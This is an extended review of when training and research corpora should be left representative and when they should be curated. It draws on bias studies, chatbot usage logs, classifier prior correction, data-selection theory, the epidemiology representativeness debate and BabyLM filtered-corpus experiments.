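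Nobody filtered this corpus for offensive content, but it was selected in other ways. It includes only works whose copyright has expired, and books from the 1990s that were already out of copyright in 2022 are unusual. The volume of text also drops sharply in 1945, which Sakai and colleagues attribute to the war and to censorship under the Allied occupation. The censors changed at the same time as the trend in the scores, which could account for a sudden jump but explains less well why the scores kept rising for decades.

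Embeddings also need a lot of text. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) trained an embedding five times on a corpus of historical newspapers and checked whether each word kept the same 20 nearest neighbours before using it to measure bias. If the neighbours change from run to run, a difference between two decades may not be meaningful.

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, used language models instead of embeddings. They collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and fine-tuned three models separately on each decade's novels. They had every version complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each, and GPT-4 sorted the answers. For Llama 3, one of the three models, the share of women among the chief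 executives rose from 8 per cent for the 1950s to 22 per cent for the 2010s. When the sentence was about someone defacing a monument, the share of answers that mentioned Islam rose from 22 to 48 per cent.

These percentages are based on few answers. The rise from 8 to 22 per cent, for example, is from 4 answers to 11. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain the rise in the share for Islam from 26 per cent in the 1990s to 38 per cent in the 2000s, but the share was already 36 per cent for the version trained on novels of the 1980s.

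The models were also trained on a great deal of modern text before they were trained on the novels. Madhusudan and colleagues could not calculate an embedding score for "CEO" in the 1950s because that decade's novels did not contain the term. They consider it an advantage that their models could still produce an answer. But a model can't have learned the term from novels that don't contain it, so its answers must draw partly on its earlier training. Every decade's version started from the same model, so the trend across decades may still come from the novels even if the level in any one decade does not.

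Their checks were mostly internal. After training on the 1950s novels, between 17 and 23 per cent of the names and places in the models' answers also occurred in those novels, up from less than 2 per cent, which shows that the models had absorbed something from the books. For the trends in bias, the researchers cited historical events that seemed to fit, but did not test the figures against employment statistics or surveys. GPT-4's classifications agreed with human judgement on 46 of 50 trial answers, but a classifier can have its own prejudices, and the results may partly reflect them. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) put names typical of five ethnic groups into 211 otherwise unchanged biographical sketches and had 19 models judge the people described. The judgements followed racial stereotypes.

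### Whose language the corpus represents

The best reply to Goldberg came from DeNeutoy, a commenter on his page. DeNeutoy agreed that in research, a model of language use should reflect how people actually use language, but doubted that a model trained on unaltered web text would do so. Emily Bender had argued on Twitter that web text does not follow the natural distribution of language use, and DeNeutoy thought this mismatch was a much clearer source of statistical bias than removing bad language.

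Goldberg's defence, that text from Reddit need only reflect Reddit, is hard to dispute but of limited use to researchers, because every corpus represents itself perfectly. Most people who study Reddit or old novels want to draw conclusions about the people who wrote or read them, so they need a corpus that is a good sample of those people's language.

MadamePratolungo answered that defence with an example. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism and violence, although the great majority of the world's two billion Muslims are not violent. She wrote that views that dominate the web may not dominate elsewhere, since many people have no internet access and many others don't post on Reddit. She asked what good reason there could be, outside a few special uses, for a text generator that misinforms its users about so many people.

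An association like the one in GPT-3 can still be a sound finding if the claim is about the people who wrote the text. Garg and colleagues measured a similar association in the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005. Throughout the period, words for terrorism were closer to words for Islam than to words for Christianity, and the gap widened after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. This is evidence about how one newspaper covered Islam, but only weak evidence about what Americans thought and no evidence about how Muslims behave. The case for leaving the text alone is strongest here, because the newspaper's archive contains nearly all the coverage that the claim is about.

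Other studies draw broader conclusions than their texts support. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* bases its conclusion on embeddings of Wikipedia and web text in dozens of languages. But a Wikipedia edition reflects the people who choose to edit it, and many countries share a language. The result may reflect a difference between countries, as the title states, or some other difference between the people who write online in each language.

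Franzese and colleagues met the problem in a corpus that nobody had cleaned afterwards. To trace how words became insults, they compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums. Newspaper editors had already filtered out offensive language, apart from rare quotations. The researchers acknowledge that a word will therefore probably seem to have turned from harmless to offensive, even if people were already using it as an insult in everyday speech.

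DeNeutoy's objection therefore limits what a researcher may conclude from web text, but it is not a reason to filter the text further. Suppose that people's access to the web and their posting habits give each text x a chance v(x) of reaching the corpus. The corpus then has a distribution proportional to v(x)p(x) instead of the population's distribution p(x). A filter that keeps texts with probability w(x) changes this to w(x)v(x)p(x), which matches the population only if w is proportional to 1/v. Designing such a filter requires knowing how much each kind of speaker is over-represented, and a list of offensive words doesn't contain that information. Filtering with the list might offset some of the web's distortion, but it might equally make it worse, and the researcher would have to account for two unknown selections instead of one.

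## The case for changing the corpus when a system has a task to perform

A company training a system to answer questions can change the training text freely if doing so improves the answers. Rogers's example, in which most everyday questions are about the time and the weather, shows why it might want to.

Suppose 80 per cent of questions are about the time or the weather, and the other 20 per cent are spread evenly over 1,000 topics. A random sample of 10,000 questions would contain about 8,000 on the time and weather and two on each other topic. A few hundred weather questions probably cover most of the ways people phrase them, so the rest add little, while two questions on tenancy law are too few to learn from. A developer who kept only 1,000 questions on the time and weather could include nine on each other topic without making the corpus larger.

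The same proportions also make a random sample of these questions a poor test, because a system that could only tell the time and report the weather would score 80 per cent.

### What people ask machines

Rogers gave no figures for her claim, and nobody records all the questions people ask each other. The nearest evidence comes from logs of what people ask machines. *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019) analysed 193,665 commands to 82 Amazon Alexa devices and 65,499 commands to 88 Google Home devices. People used the devices most for music, search and controlling household appliances. Mozilla mentions weather reports, timers and alarms only in a longer list of specific uses.

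Requests to chatbots are even further from her example. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 per cent of them. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and programming was a relatively small use. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses led in the second quarter of 2026, and that images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent of messages.

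These records show that Rogers's proportions would be wrong for a chatbot, though they do not refute her, since she was writing about daily life in general. The natural distribution of requests also depends heavily on the product. In *ShareChat* (2025), which compares conversations with five chatbots, people were seeking information in 63.3 per cent of messages to Perplexity but 34.2 per cent of messages to ChatGPT. People presumably take a question to the tool they expect to answer it. A log of past requests therefore partly reflects what earlier systems did well, and a developer who copies its proportions may train a new system for the strengths of the old ones.

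Broad categories also hide details that a system needs for its task. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When they grouped each country's conversations by topic without using OpenAI's categories, they found health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The workers were volunteers and do not represent their countries. But over the three years studied, the share of their conversations in which they mainly expressed themselves rose from a few per cent to roughly a fifth or more, so a corpus matched to the requests of 2023 would have been out of date by 2026.

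A developer may also have good reason to depart from an accurate record of use. Martinez (2026), in *Measuring GEO Visibility*, distinguishes an estimate of how often people make each kind of request from a panel of requests weighted by someone's priorities, and argues that the panel is not a faulty version of the estimate. Martinez took published figures on how often a search engine produced an AI-written answer for three sets of queries, and averaged them using two different weightings. One gave 39.7 per cent and the other 70.5 per cent, although the rate for each set of queries stayed the same.

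A developer who devotes a tenth of the training questions to medical emergencies is setting a priority, and may know that such questions are rare. It would be a mistake to report the system's average score on those questions as the share of users' requests it can handle.

### Too few examples

Words and grammatical constructions roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few are very common and most are rare. Rogers cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa, on increasing amounts of text. It learned English irregular verb forms from fewer than 10 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens, it still struggled with island effects, the rules that make a question such as "What did you meet the man who bought?" ungrammatical. Rogers concludes that a model needs a strong enough signal for whatever it has to learn, and that it may fail even with one.

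The experiment doesn't isolate rarity, because island effects are also more abstract than verb forms. Corpora have also grown. A construction that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about 3,000 examples in a corpus of 30 billion tokens, but about 249,000 in one of 2.49 trillion, the amount one Google model had trained on by 2021. For a large general model, rarity alone is now a weaker reason to rebalance the corpus. It remains a strong reason where examples are scarce or expensive, as they usually are in test sets and hand-labeled data.

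Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2021) built the test set in *SynthBio* partly for this reason. The existing test set, WikiBio, tests whether a system can turn a list of facts about a notable person into a short biography. Spies make up 0.03 per cent of WikiBio and mountaineers 0.009 per cent. If those shares hold in its 72,831 test biographies, it has about 22 spies and seven mountaineers, too few to show how well a system writes about either. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to draft fictional people, had human raters correct the drafts, and gave each of eight occupations 12.5 per cent of the set, which makes about 280 spies among 2,249 people.

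SynthBio also balances gender, so 37 per cent of its biographies mainly use "she", compared with 12 per cent in WikiBio's test set. One in eight of its subjects is a spy, so it doesn't represent notable people accurately, but it lets a developer compare a model's performance across occupations. The largest model tested mentioned 35 per cent of the listed facts on WikiBio and 33 per cent on SynthBio. This small difference can't show that rare occupations are harder, because SynthBio's lists of facts are also longer.

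### A detector trained on equal shares

Suppose a company wants to detect harassing messages, which make up 1 per cent of the messages its users send. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them, and a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time. So the company trains its detector on 5,000 harassing and 5,000 harmless messages instead. This gives the detector fifty times as many examples of harassment, and it can no longer score well by flagging nothing.

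The detector then gives a new message a score of 0.9. If the score is accurate for the balanced sample, the odds of harassment there are 0.9/0.1, or 9. Since harassing and harmless messages were equally common in training, messages like this one must be nine times as frequent among harassing messages as among harmless ones. Among real messages, the odds of harassment before anyone looks at the text are 0.01/0.99. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

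9 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.091.

Odds of 0.091 correspond to a probability of 0.091/1.091, or about 8.3 per cent. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker set out this correction in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). If the training shares had been unequal, the company would also have had to divide by the odds in the training sample.

Counting messages gives the same answer. Say the detector scores 45 per cent of harassing messages and 5 per cent of harmless ones at 0.9. Of 10,000 real messages, 100 are harassing, so 45 of those and 495 harmless ones get that score. Of the 540 messages with that score, 45 are harassing, or 8.3 per cent.

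The error is even larger if someone uses the scores to estimate how common harassment is. Suppose all the other messages get the same lower score, which is 0.37 on the balanced sample. The average score over the 10,000 real messages is then about 0.40, which would mean that two messages in five are harassing. After the correction, the average is 0.01, the true rate. Training on equal shares helped the detector learn, but its scores overstate how common harassment is until someone corrects them.

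The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a company that has moderators read the 50 highest-scoring messages each day doesn't need it. A company that flags everything above a fixed score does, because the right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harassing message is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the company should flag any message whose true probability of harassment exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. That includes the message with a probability of 8.3 per cent, although it is probably harmless.

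The harm done by errors varies just as much for systems that write text. Rogers notes that GPT-2 could memorise personal contact details that appeared on only a few web pages. Those pages contribute almost nothing to the average training loss, but revealing one person's address may do more harm than thousands of clumsy sentences.

The correction works only if the harassing and harmless messages in training each resemble those in use. If the company found its harassing examples by searching arguments about football, the detector may learn to treat football as a sign of harassment, and no single multiplier will fix that. Rogers mentions this problem in collections of abusive tweets, where "football" may be a frequent word although most fans are peaceful. Testing on more tweets from the same collection would not expose the error. The company would have to add peaceful messages about football,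 making the corpus less like the original collection and more like the messages the detector will be used on.

Attackers make those conditions harder to predict. Rogers describes a case in which researchers found text that made a reading-comprehension system answer any "why" question with "to kill American people". Ordinary users would be unlikely to type such text, so their usual questions do little to reveal this weakness.

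### Better in the end, or only sooner

A change to the corpus that improves a system after a fixed amount of training may have made it permanently better, or may only have helped it reach the same level with less data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call the first effect advancement and the second acceleration. Advancement lowers the level at which error on the target (the text or task by which the developer judges the system) settles as the training data grows without limit. Acceleration reduces the number of examples the model needs to reach a given level of error. One change can have both effects.

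Their central result is that if the training objective already coincides with the target objective, no curation can achieve advancement. The proof takes a few lines. Let R(θ) be the average loss of a model θ on the target, θ₀ the model that results from the uncurated data, and θ_w the model that results from some curated version. With unlimited data, training on the uncurated corpus finds the model with the lowest average loss on that corpus. If this loss is the same function as R, then θ₀ has the lowest possible R, and

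R(θ₀) ≤ R(θ_w)

for every possible curation w. Curation can still save data, but the saving matters less as training continues.

Rogers's example therefore depends on the developer's goals and resources. If a developer wants the highest average score on the questions people ask in daily life, and has unlimited data and training, a random sample of those questions is ideal, including those about the weather. Rebalancing helps if the sample is limited, or if the developer wants to give other topics more weight than their frequency does. Most developers meet at least one of these conditions.

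When the training data differ from the target, curation can help no matter how much data there is. Wang and colleagues showed this for a perceptron, a simple model that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. If the boundary in the training labels is at an angle φ to the target boundary, a perceptron trained on unlimited data has an error of φ/π on the target. Discarding the examples whose labels contradict the target halves the error to φ/2π, though applying this rule requires knowing the target. For an angle of 36 degrees, the error falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

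### Measuring the gap

Developers can't directly observe how two distributions of text differ, so Wang and colleagues propose a measurement, Δ, from a single training run on the uncurated data. For each part of the target, they take the model's loss on target text and subtract its loss on the corresponding text it has trained on, weighting each loss by that text's share. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so they then subtract the same difference calculated for a reference model that did not train on this data. Δ is the sum of the absolute values of the results. They treat it as a sign of a real gap if it is more than three standard deviations above the values from runs with no gap.

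They tested this on models with 160 million parameters, using text from seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and GitHub. They compared a baseline that drew equally on every available source with five published methods for finding better proportions. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, so lower is better.

| Setting | Δ | Equal shares | Five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
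| Target weights all seven sources equally | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66–20.17 |
| Target is a source missing from training | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17–41.08 |
| Little text, so small sources repeat | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02–28.24 |

With no gap, one method was ahead by 3.5 points partway through training, but its lead disappeared by the end. When the target was Common Crawl and the training text excluded it, every method gained at least eight points, largely by using more of C4, a related collection of web text. In the third setting, the researchers cut the corpus to 300 million tokens. Training then repeated the small sources so often that the model began to memorise them, and the methods helped by using those sources less. The pattern also held for models with 1.1 billion parameters, where the best method gained 0.11, 5.31 and 2.29 points in the three settings.

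In a second set of experiments, the researchers selected individual passages. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages and tested it on eight sets of maths and science questions. Training on all 5 billion tokens gave an average accuracy of 17.2 per cent, and training on a random 60 per cent of them gave 16.4 per cent. Three selection rules that ignored the target did worse than random selection, at 14.3 to 14.9 per cent.

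Two other rules, RHO-1 and BLADE, score passages by their value for a chosen target. When the target was more of the same web pages (Δ = 0.016), they reached 14.5 and 17.5 per cent. When it was a blend of two collections of maths training problems (Δ = 0.158), they reached 27.1 and 31.3 per cent with the same number of tokens from the same pool. Across different blends, BLADE's gain over training on everything rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points as the target moved away from the web pages. A developer who can supply examples of the task can therefore gain much more than one who selects for "quality" in general.

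In the first set of experiments, the "uncurated" baseline was itself curated, because it gave equal shares to seven sources that differ greatly in size. It did well there because the target also weighted the sources equally. The theorem favours whichever proportions match the target, whether or not they are the natural ones. A low Δ doesn't rule out a gap, since different texts can produce similar losses.

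Even if curation only speeds up training, that is useful in practice because no developer trains forever. If curation lets a model reach the same performance with half the data, the developer can use the saved compute to train a larger model.

Mohri and colleagues found that large models did best on an unfiltered crawl, even though the test text was unlike the crawl. That seems to conflict with these gains, but a mismatch between training and test text only makes improvement possible, and a filter may fail to reduce the mismatch. Model size may also matter. A perceptron has one boundary for all its data, so it must compromise between sources that call for different boundaries. A large language model can learn to predict forum posts and textbooks separately, so it may lose little by training on both.

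### Judging texts together

The value of a text depends on what else is in the corpus. One more weather question is useful to a system trained on ten of them, but not to one trained on 8,000. Most selection methods miss this because they score each text alone. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested how much this dependence matters for text that a language model had rewritten from low-quality web pages.

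They assembled groups of 5,120 texts with nearly the same average individual score, ranging from a single cluster of similar texts to a mixture of 20 clusters. They scored each group by how much training on the whole group changed a model's loss on 128 reference examples. Then they continued training a 400-million-parameter model on groups chosen by this score, by the individual scores or at random, using the same settings and number of steps.

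On three tests that require the model to write an answer, selection by group raised performance by 16.9 per cent relative to the starting model. Selection by individual scores raised it by 6.3 per cent and random selection by 4.7 per cent. On five multiple-choice tests, all three methods raised performance by similar amounts, between 3.8 and 4.8 per cent.

Much of the advantage comes from one test, SQuAD, where the score rose from 7.5 to 16.2 per cent. On the other two written tests, the gains are 5.4 per cent for selection by group and 1.9 per cent for random selection. With groups twice as large, the advantage on all three shrinks to 9.1 against 7.2 per cent. The design also put the individual scores at a disadvantage, because the researchers had made them nearly equal across groups. The experiment is good evidence that individual scores can miss something important, but weaker evidence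 of how much a developer would gain in practice.

### When nobody knows the future use

In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) give the usual principle that the best dataset is the one closest to the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. They add that this target is fairly clear for a model with a specific domain or task, but much less so for a general-purpose model. If nobody can predict what people will ask, every change to the corpus favors some uses over others based on a guess, so natural data may seem the safest choice.

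Some evidence supports this view. Neyman recommended proportional sampling when a survey's future uses are unknown. The three selection rules that ignored the target did worse than choosing passages at random. The growth of expressive conversations shows that use also changes quickly. A developer who discarded personal writing as low-quality text in 2023 would have lost material that suits a growing share of requests.

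But a web crawl reflects the proportions in which people publish different kinds of text, while ChatGPT's users mostly want guidance, information and help with writing. Leaving the crawl unchanged means betting that future requests will resemble published pages, and the usage records give little reason to expect that. The objection is a good argument for keeping many kinds of text in the corpus, but a poor one for keeping them in the proportions found online.

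A developer who doesn't know the future proportions of different kinds of request can still test a system under a range of them. Martinez gives an invented example with two systems. System A succeeds on 30 per cent of open-ended requests and 90 per cent of requests to check something the user names, while system B succeeds on 50 and 60 per cent. A has the higher average unless open-ended requests make up more than 60 per cent of use, so the developer only has to judge whether they are likely to. If one system were better at both kinds of request, the developer wouldn't need to make that judgment.

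Developers can also train a model on broad text first and select text for a task later. In Wang and colleagues' maths experiment, TinyLlama had finished its original pretraining before they chose any passages. A developer who later wants a system for another task can start again from the broadly trained model.

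## The case for designed corpora in science

Rogers's rule sorts corpora by purpose, so scholars should leave a representative sample alone, while developers may reshape their corpora. But some scientists also reshape corpora for research. They delete a construction from the training text, or scramble its word order, and see what a model fails to learn. Epidemiologists have argued at length about whether research into the causes of disease needs a representative sample.

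### The dispute in epidemiology

In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) accepted that opinion polls and public-health work may need representative samples, but argued that scientific studies should not aim for them. Immunologists who experiment on hamsters, for example, do not seek a representative sample of the world's hamsters. Two advisers to the National Children's Study, a very expensive American project, had resigned over the question when a change of design threatened the study's representativeness.

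Rothman (2014) explained in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* that a pollster applies a figure from a sample to the population it came from, while a scientist wants a correct statement about how nature works. To get one, the study must first give the right answer about its own subjects. This is easier if the subjects differ only in the factor under study, so biologists prefer mice with the same genes and surroundings.

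His example involving people is Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of smoking and mortality among male British doctors. The doctors differed from the world's smokers in sex, nationality, class and much else. But because they were all men in one profession, neither sex nor occupation could explain why the smokers among them died sooner. The same doctors would have been useless for estimating how many people in Britain smoked.

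But an effect can differ between groups. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, agreed with most of the argument but added that causes usually act in combination, so how strongly a factor is associated with a disease depends on how common the other causes are in the population. One example, which Rothman discusses, is a trial of the anaemia drug darbepoetin alfa in 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease. Among patients who had never had a stroke, 2 per cent of those on placebo and 4 per cent of those on the drug had one during the trial. Among patients with a previous stroke, the figures were 4 and 12 per cent.

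If h is the share of patients with a previous stroke, the drug raises the overall risk by

2(1 − h) + 8h = 2 + 6h

percentage points. That is 2.6 points if a tenth of the patients have had a stroke, and 5 points if half have. A doctor who knows a patient's history needs only the figure for that group, which a trial can estimate whatever mix of patients it recruits. A health service that wants to predict how many strokes the drug will cause also needs to know the mix among its own patients. To study such differences, Rothman would recruit evenly across the groups, much as Biber wanted plenty of both letters and conversation.

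Overlooking these differences can make sound studies seem to contradict each other. Large observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause, while two randomized trials found no benefit or even harm. According to a reanalysis that Rothman cites, the effect of hormones varied greatly with age and time since menopause, and the women in the two kinds of study differed in both.

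Ebrahim and Davey Smith, who edited the journal that published the exchange, dissented more sharply in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* (2013). They thought Rothman and colleagues had belittled description, on which all health planning depends. They also argued that an unrepresentative sample can give wrong answers about causes. Among volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society, heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, although alcohol raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes strokes. Ebrahim and Davey Smith suspected that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are unusually healthy in other ways.

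Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose heavy drinking raises everyone's risk of stroke by half. Among moderate drinkers the risk is 1 per cent for people who exercise and 3 per cent for people who don't, so among heavy drinkers it is 1.5 and 4.5 per cent. If half of the moderate drinkers in the study exercise, their average risk is 2 per cent. If 90 per cent of the heavy drinkers who volunteer exercise, their average is 1.8 per cent, and heavy drinking looks slightly protective. Researchers who recorded exercise could recover the true effect by comparing heavy and moderate drinkers with the same exercise habits, but researchers can't adjust for a difference they didn't measure.

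It is less clear how often this happens. Nohr and Olsen reported that associations in a Danish birth cohort differed little from those in the whole population, though only 60 per cent of the people invited had joined. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, defended UK Biobank, which recruited about 5.5 per cent of the people it approached. Ebrahim and Davey Smith expected Biobank to give sound results about genes, which rarely influence who volunteers, but were wary of its results about habits and surroundings.

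The two sides largely agreed about the role of representative samples in description. Elwood wrote that representativeness is "critical" for measuring how frequent something is. Rothman and colleagues repeated in their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference* (2013), that public-health professionals may rely on representative samples to describe a population's health.

Researchers who train language models can avoid much of the trouble with volunteers by copying a corpus, altering the copy, and training the same kind of model on each version.

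### Removing a construction from the training text

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, investigated how a model learns such a rare pattern. They used a corpus of 100 million words from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on about as much language as a child hears. They found the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02 per cent of the utterances. They then removed these utterances, repeated other text to restore the original length, and trained three models on each version of the corpus.

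The test used 2,027 examples that people had rated as clearly acceptable, none of which occurred in the corpus. A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The scores were adjusted for how common the individual words were in each corpus. Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70 per cent of the items, and models trained without the construction passed 47 per cent.

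Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would place that phrase first 20 per cent of the time. The 47 per cent is well above that figure too.

The search might also have missed some examples. To test whether a few missed examples could explain the result, Misra and Mahowald added 300 phrases in an ungrammatical order, like "five beautiful a days", to another copy of the corpus. This made almost no difference to how well models handled that order, so 300 missed examples would probably not have taught them the grammatical order. Even when the ungrammatical order replaced every genuine example, models passed only 37 per cent of the equivalent test on it. Models trained without the grammatical order scored higher on the test of that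 order.

Other phrases in the corpus must therefore support the construction. To find them, Misra and Mahowald made more copies, each lacking both the construction and one kind of related phrase.

| Removed along with the construction | Number in the corpus | Effect on the construction's score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
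| Phrases like "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough phrases to make numerals follow "a" or "an" as often as adjectives do | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random utterances | 571,874 | Little |

The random deletions show that the drops did not come just from losing text. Models apparently learn from "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" that English can treat a plural quantity as a single thing. When the genuine examples stayed in the corpus, removing the related phrases mattered much less. Nohr and Olsen's point about causes therefore applies to corpora too, because the effect of removing one kind of evidence depends on what other evidence remains. In a corpus with few phrases like "a few plums", losing the 2,448 examples would presumably cause a drop of more than 23 points.

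No natural corpus could have supplied this comparison, because one that happened to lack "a beautiful five days" would probably be unusual in other ways, such as subject matter or formality.

*Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to other constructions. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines indirect evidence as text from which a learner has to infer that a construction is grammatical without having observed it. One filter, the example used in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), removes every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet". Models trained on the remaining text then have to judge sentences of that kind.

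Patil and colleagues trained both transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads text one word at a time. The transformers predicted text better, but the two did equally well on the grammar tests, and the filtering had little effect on the judgements of either. Transformers are therefore not the only networks that can do without direct examples.

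The same experiment can also vary the amount of text. In a seminar talk on how models learn to form questions, Warstadt (2023) described a design with 48 models. It covered every combination of filtered or unfiltered text, written or spoken language, and four corpus sizes from 1 million to 1 billion words, with three runs of each. Such a design can show whether direct examples matter less as a corpus grows, which a single pair of models cannot.

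### Alterations with side effects

An altered corpus can differ from the original in ways the researcher did not intend. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) compared ordinary text with versions rewritten to follow grammars that human languages are unlikely to have. The rewriting relied on software that analyses sentence structure, and a manual check found numerous errors. The altered text was therefore also noisier, and according to the paper, this noise may partly or entirely explain its findings. A fairer comparison would add a similar number of errors to the ordinary text.

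Comparing corpora that differ naturally is even riskier. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, measured the risk with artificial languages, for which they knew the true probability of every string. One of their languages contains strings made only of a's, and strings that begin with b and contain an odd number of b's. The odd-number rule is hard for transformers to learn.

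Researchers usually study how many examples a model needs by varying the language's probabilities at random, training a model on text from each variant, and checking whether models that happened to see more examples do better. But a variant with more odd-number strings also has a different average string length, so the number of examples isn't the only thing that changes. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead devised a way to draw a corpus with an exact number of examples from any variant, so that this number no longer depends on the variant's other properties.

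The two methods gave different answers in all three settings. In one, which used many random languages, the usual method showed a trend in the wrong direction, because languages that rarely produced a given pattern tended to have other features that affected learning. With the number of examples controlled, the transformer stopped improving on the odd-number strings as examples increased, while an LSTM's error fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Natural language is harder to control than these artificial languages, so simple correlations between frequency and performance deserve at least as much suspicion there.

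### Learning from what a child hears

Some claims about learning do depend on a realistic corpus. Noam Chomsky argued that the language children hear is too limited for them to work out its grammar without innate constraints on what a grammar can be. A model trained on trillions of words can't settle this, because no child hears that many.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits its main contests to 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite studies in which children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Since 2025 the rules have also limited training to ten passes through the text, but they don't limit the amount of computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). Choshen, Cotterell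 and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new contest in English, Dutch and Chinese.

Bazin and colleagues compared the winners of the first three rounds, along with related models, on BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs in which a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, did best, scoring 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. The 2025 winners did not beat it. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their combined judgements score 96 per cent. On a newer test of the constructions in Chomsky's argument, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words, and was barely above chance on forming questions.

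Entrants who arranged the text from simple to complex, roughly as a child meets it, saw no consistent gain. Methods that adjust to the model's progress had more effect, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word contest used one that hides easily predicted words less often during training. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models from the 2024 round represent many grammatical constructions, including some that look identical on the surface.

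The corpora are only partly realistic. Bazin and colleagues estimated how much of each winner's training text was transcribed speech of any kind, and how much was speech to children.

| Winner | Transcribed speech | Speech to children |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 56% | 11% |
| 2024 | 19% | 10% |
| 2025, 10 million words | 58% | 0% |
| 2025, 100 million words | 58% | 29% |

Even these figures are generous, because they count film subtitles as speech, and the main collection of speech to children includes what the children said themselves. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) puts the "developmentally plausible" share of the 2023 corpora at 39 per cent. The 2024 winner took only a third of its text from the official corpus and the rest from educational web pages and text written by another language model. A model trained on 100 million words ten times over processes a billion words, whereas a child hears each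 sentence once.

Realism seems to make little difference to the scores. GPT-2 did equally well on BLiMP whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia, though in another study it did better with a child-oriented corpus. Bazin and colleagues infer that models and children learn in different ways. That may be true, but BLiMP mostly covers constructions found in any kind of text, so it might not detect the difference. Many of their comparisons also have the weakness that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues identified, because the models differ in design as well as in training text.

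How realistic a corpus must be also depends on the result. If a model masters a rule, that counts against Chomsky only if the corpus was no richer than what a child hears, so edited prose and repeated passes over the same text weaken the evidence. If the model fails, that supports him only if the corpus was no poorer than the child's experience. Every text corpus is poorer in one way, because it lacks the pointing and shared looking that accompany parents' speech. Most BabyLM corpora are therefore too rich in some ways and too poor in others, which makes both successes and failures hard to interpret.

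### How often, or what causes what

A researcher usually needs a representative sample if her claim is about how often something occurs, but not if it is about what causes what. *Applying results from clinical trials* illustrates this with tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. Researchers need a well-run trial to find out whether the drug helps injured patients, but the trial's patients need not represent everyone who will receive it. Finding out what proportion of injured patients receive the drug requires a survey of a representative sample, and the result holds only for one place and time. Schooling and Jones (2014), in *Is representativeness the right question?*, add that such descriptions need regular updates.

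A researcher needs a representative corpus, either unaltered or with known weights, to make claims about how often people write something. If she is studying what a kind of text teaches a model, she may remove or rewrite as much as she likes, but she has to compare the resulting model with one trained on the unaltered corpus. Without the 70 per cent baseline in Misra and Mahowald's experiment, nobody could tell from the 47 per cent how much the missing examples had contributed.

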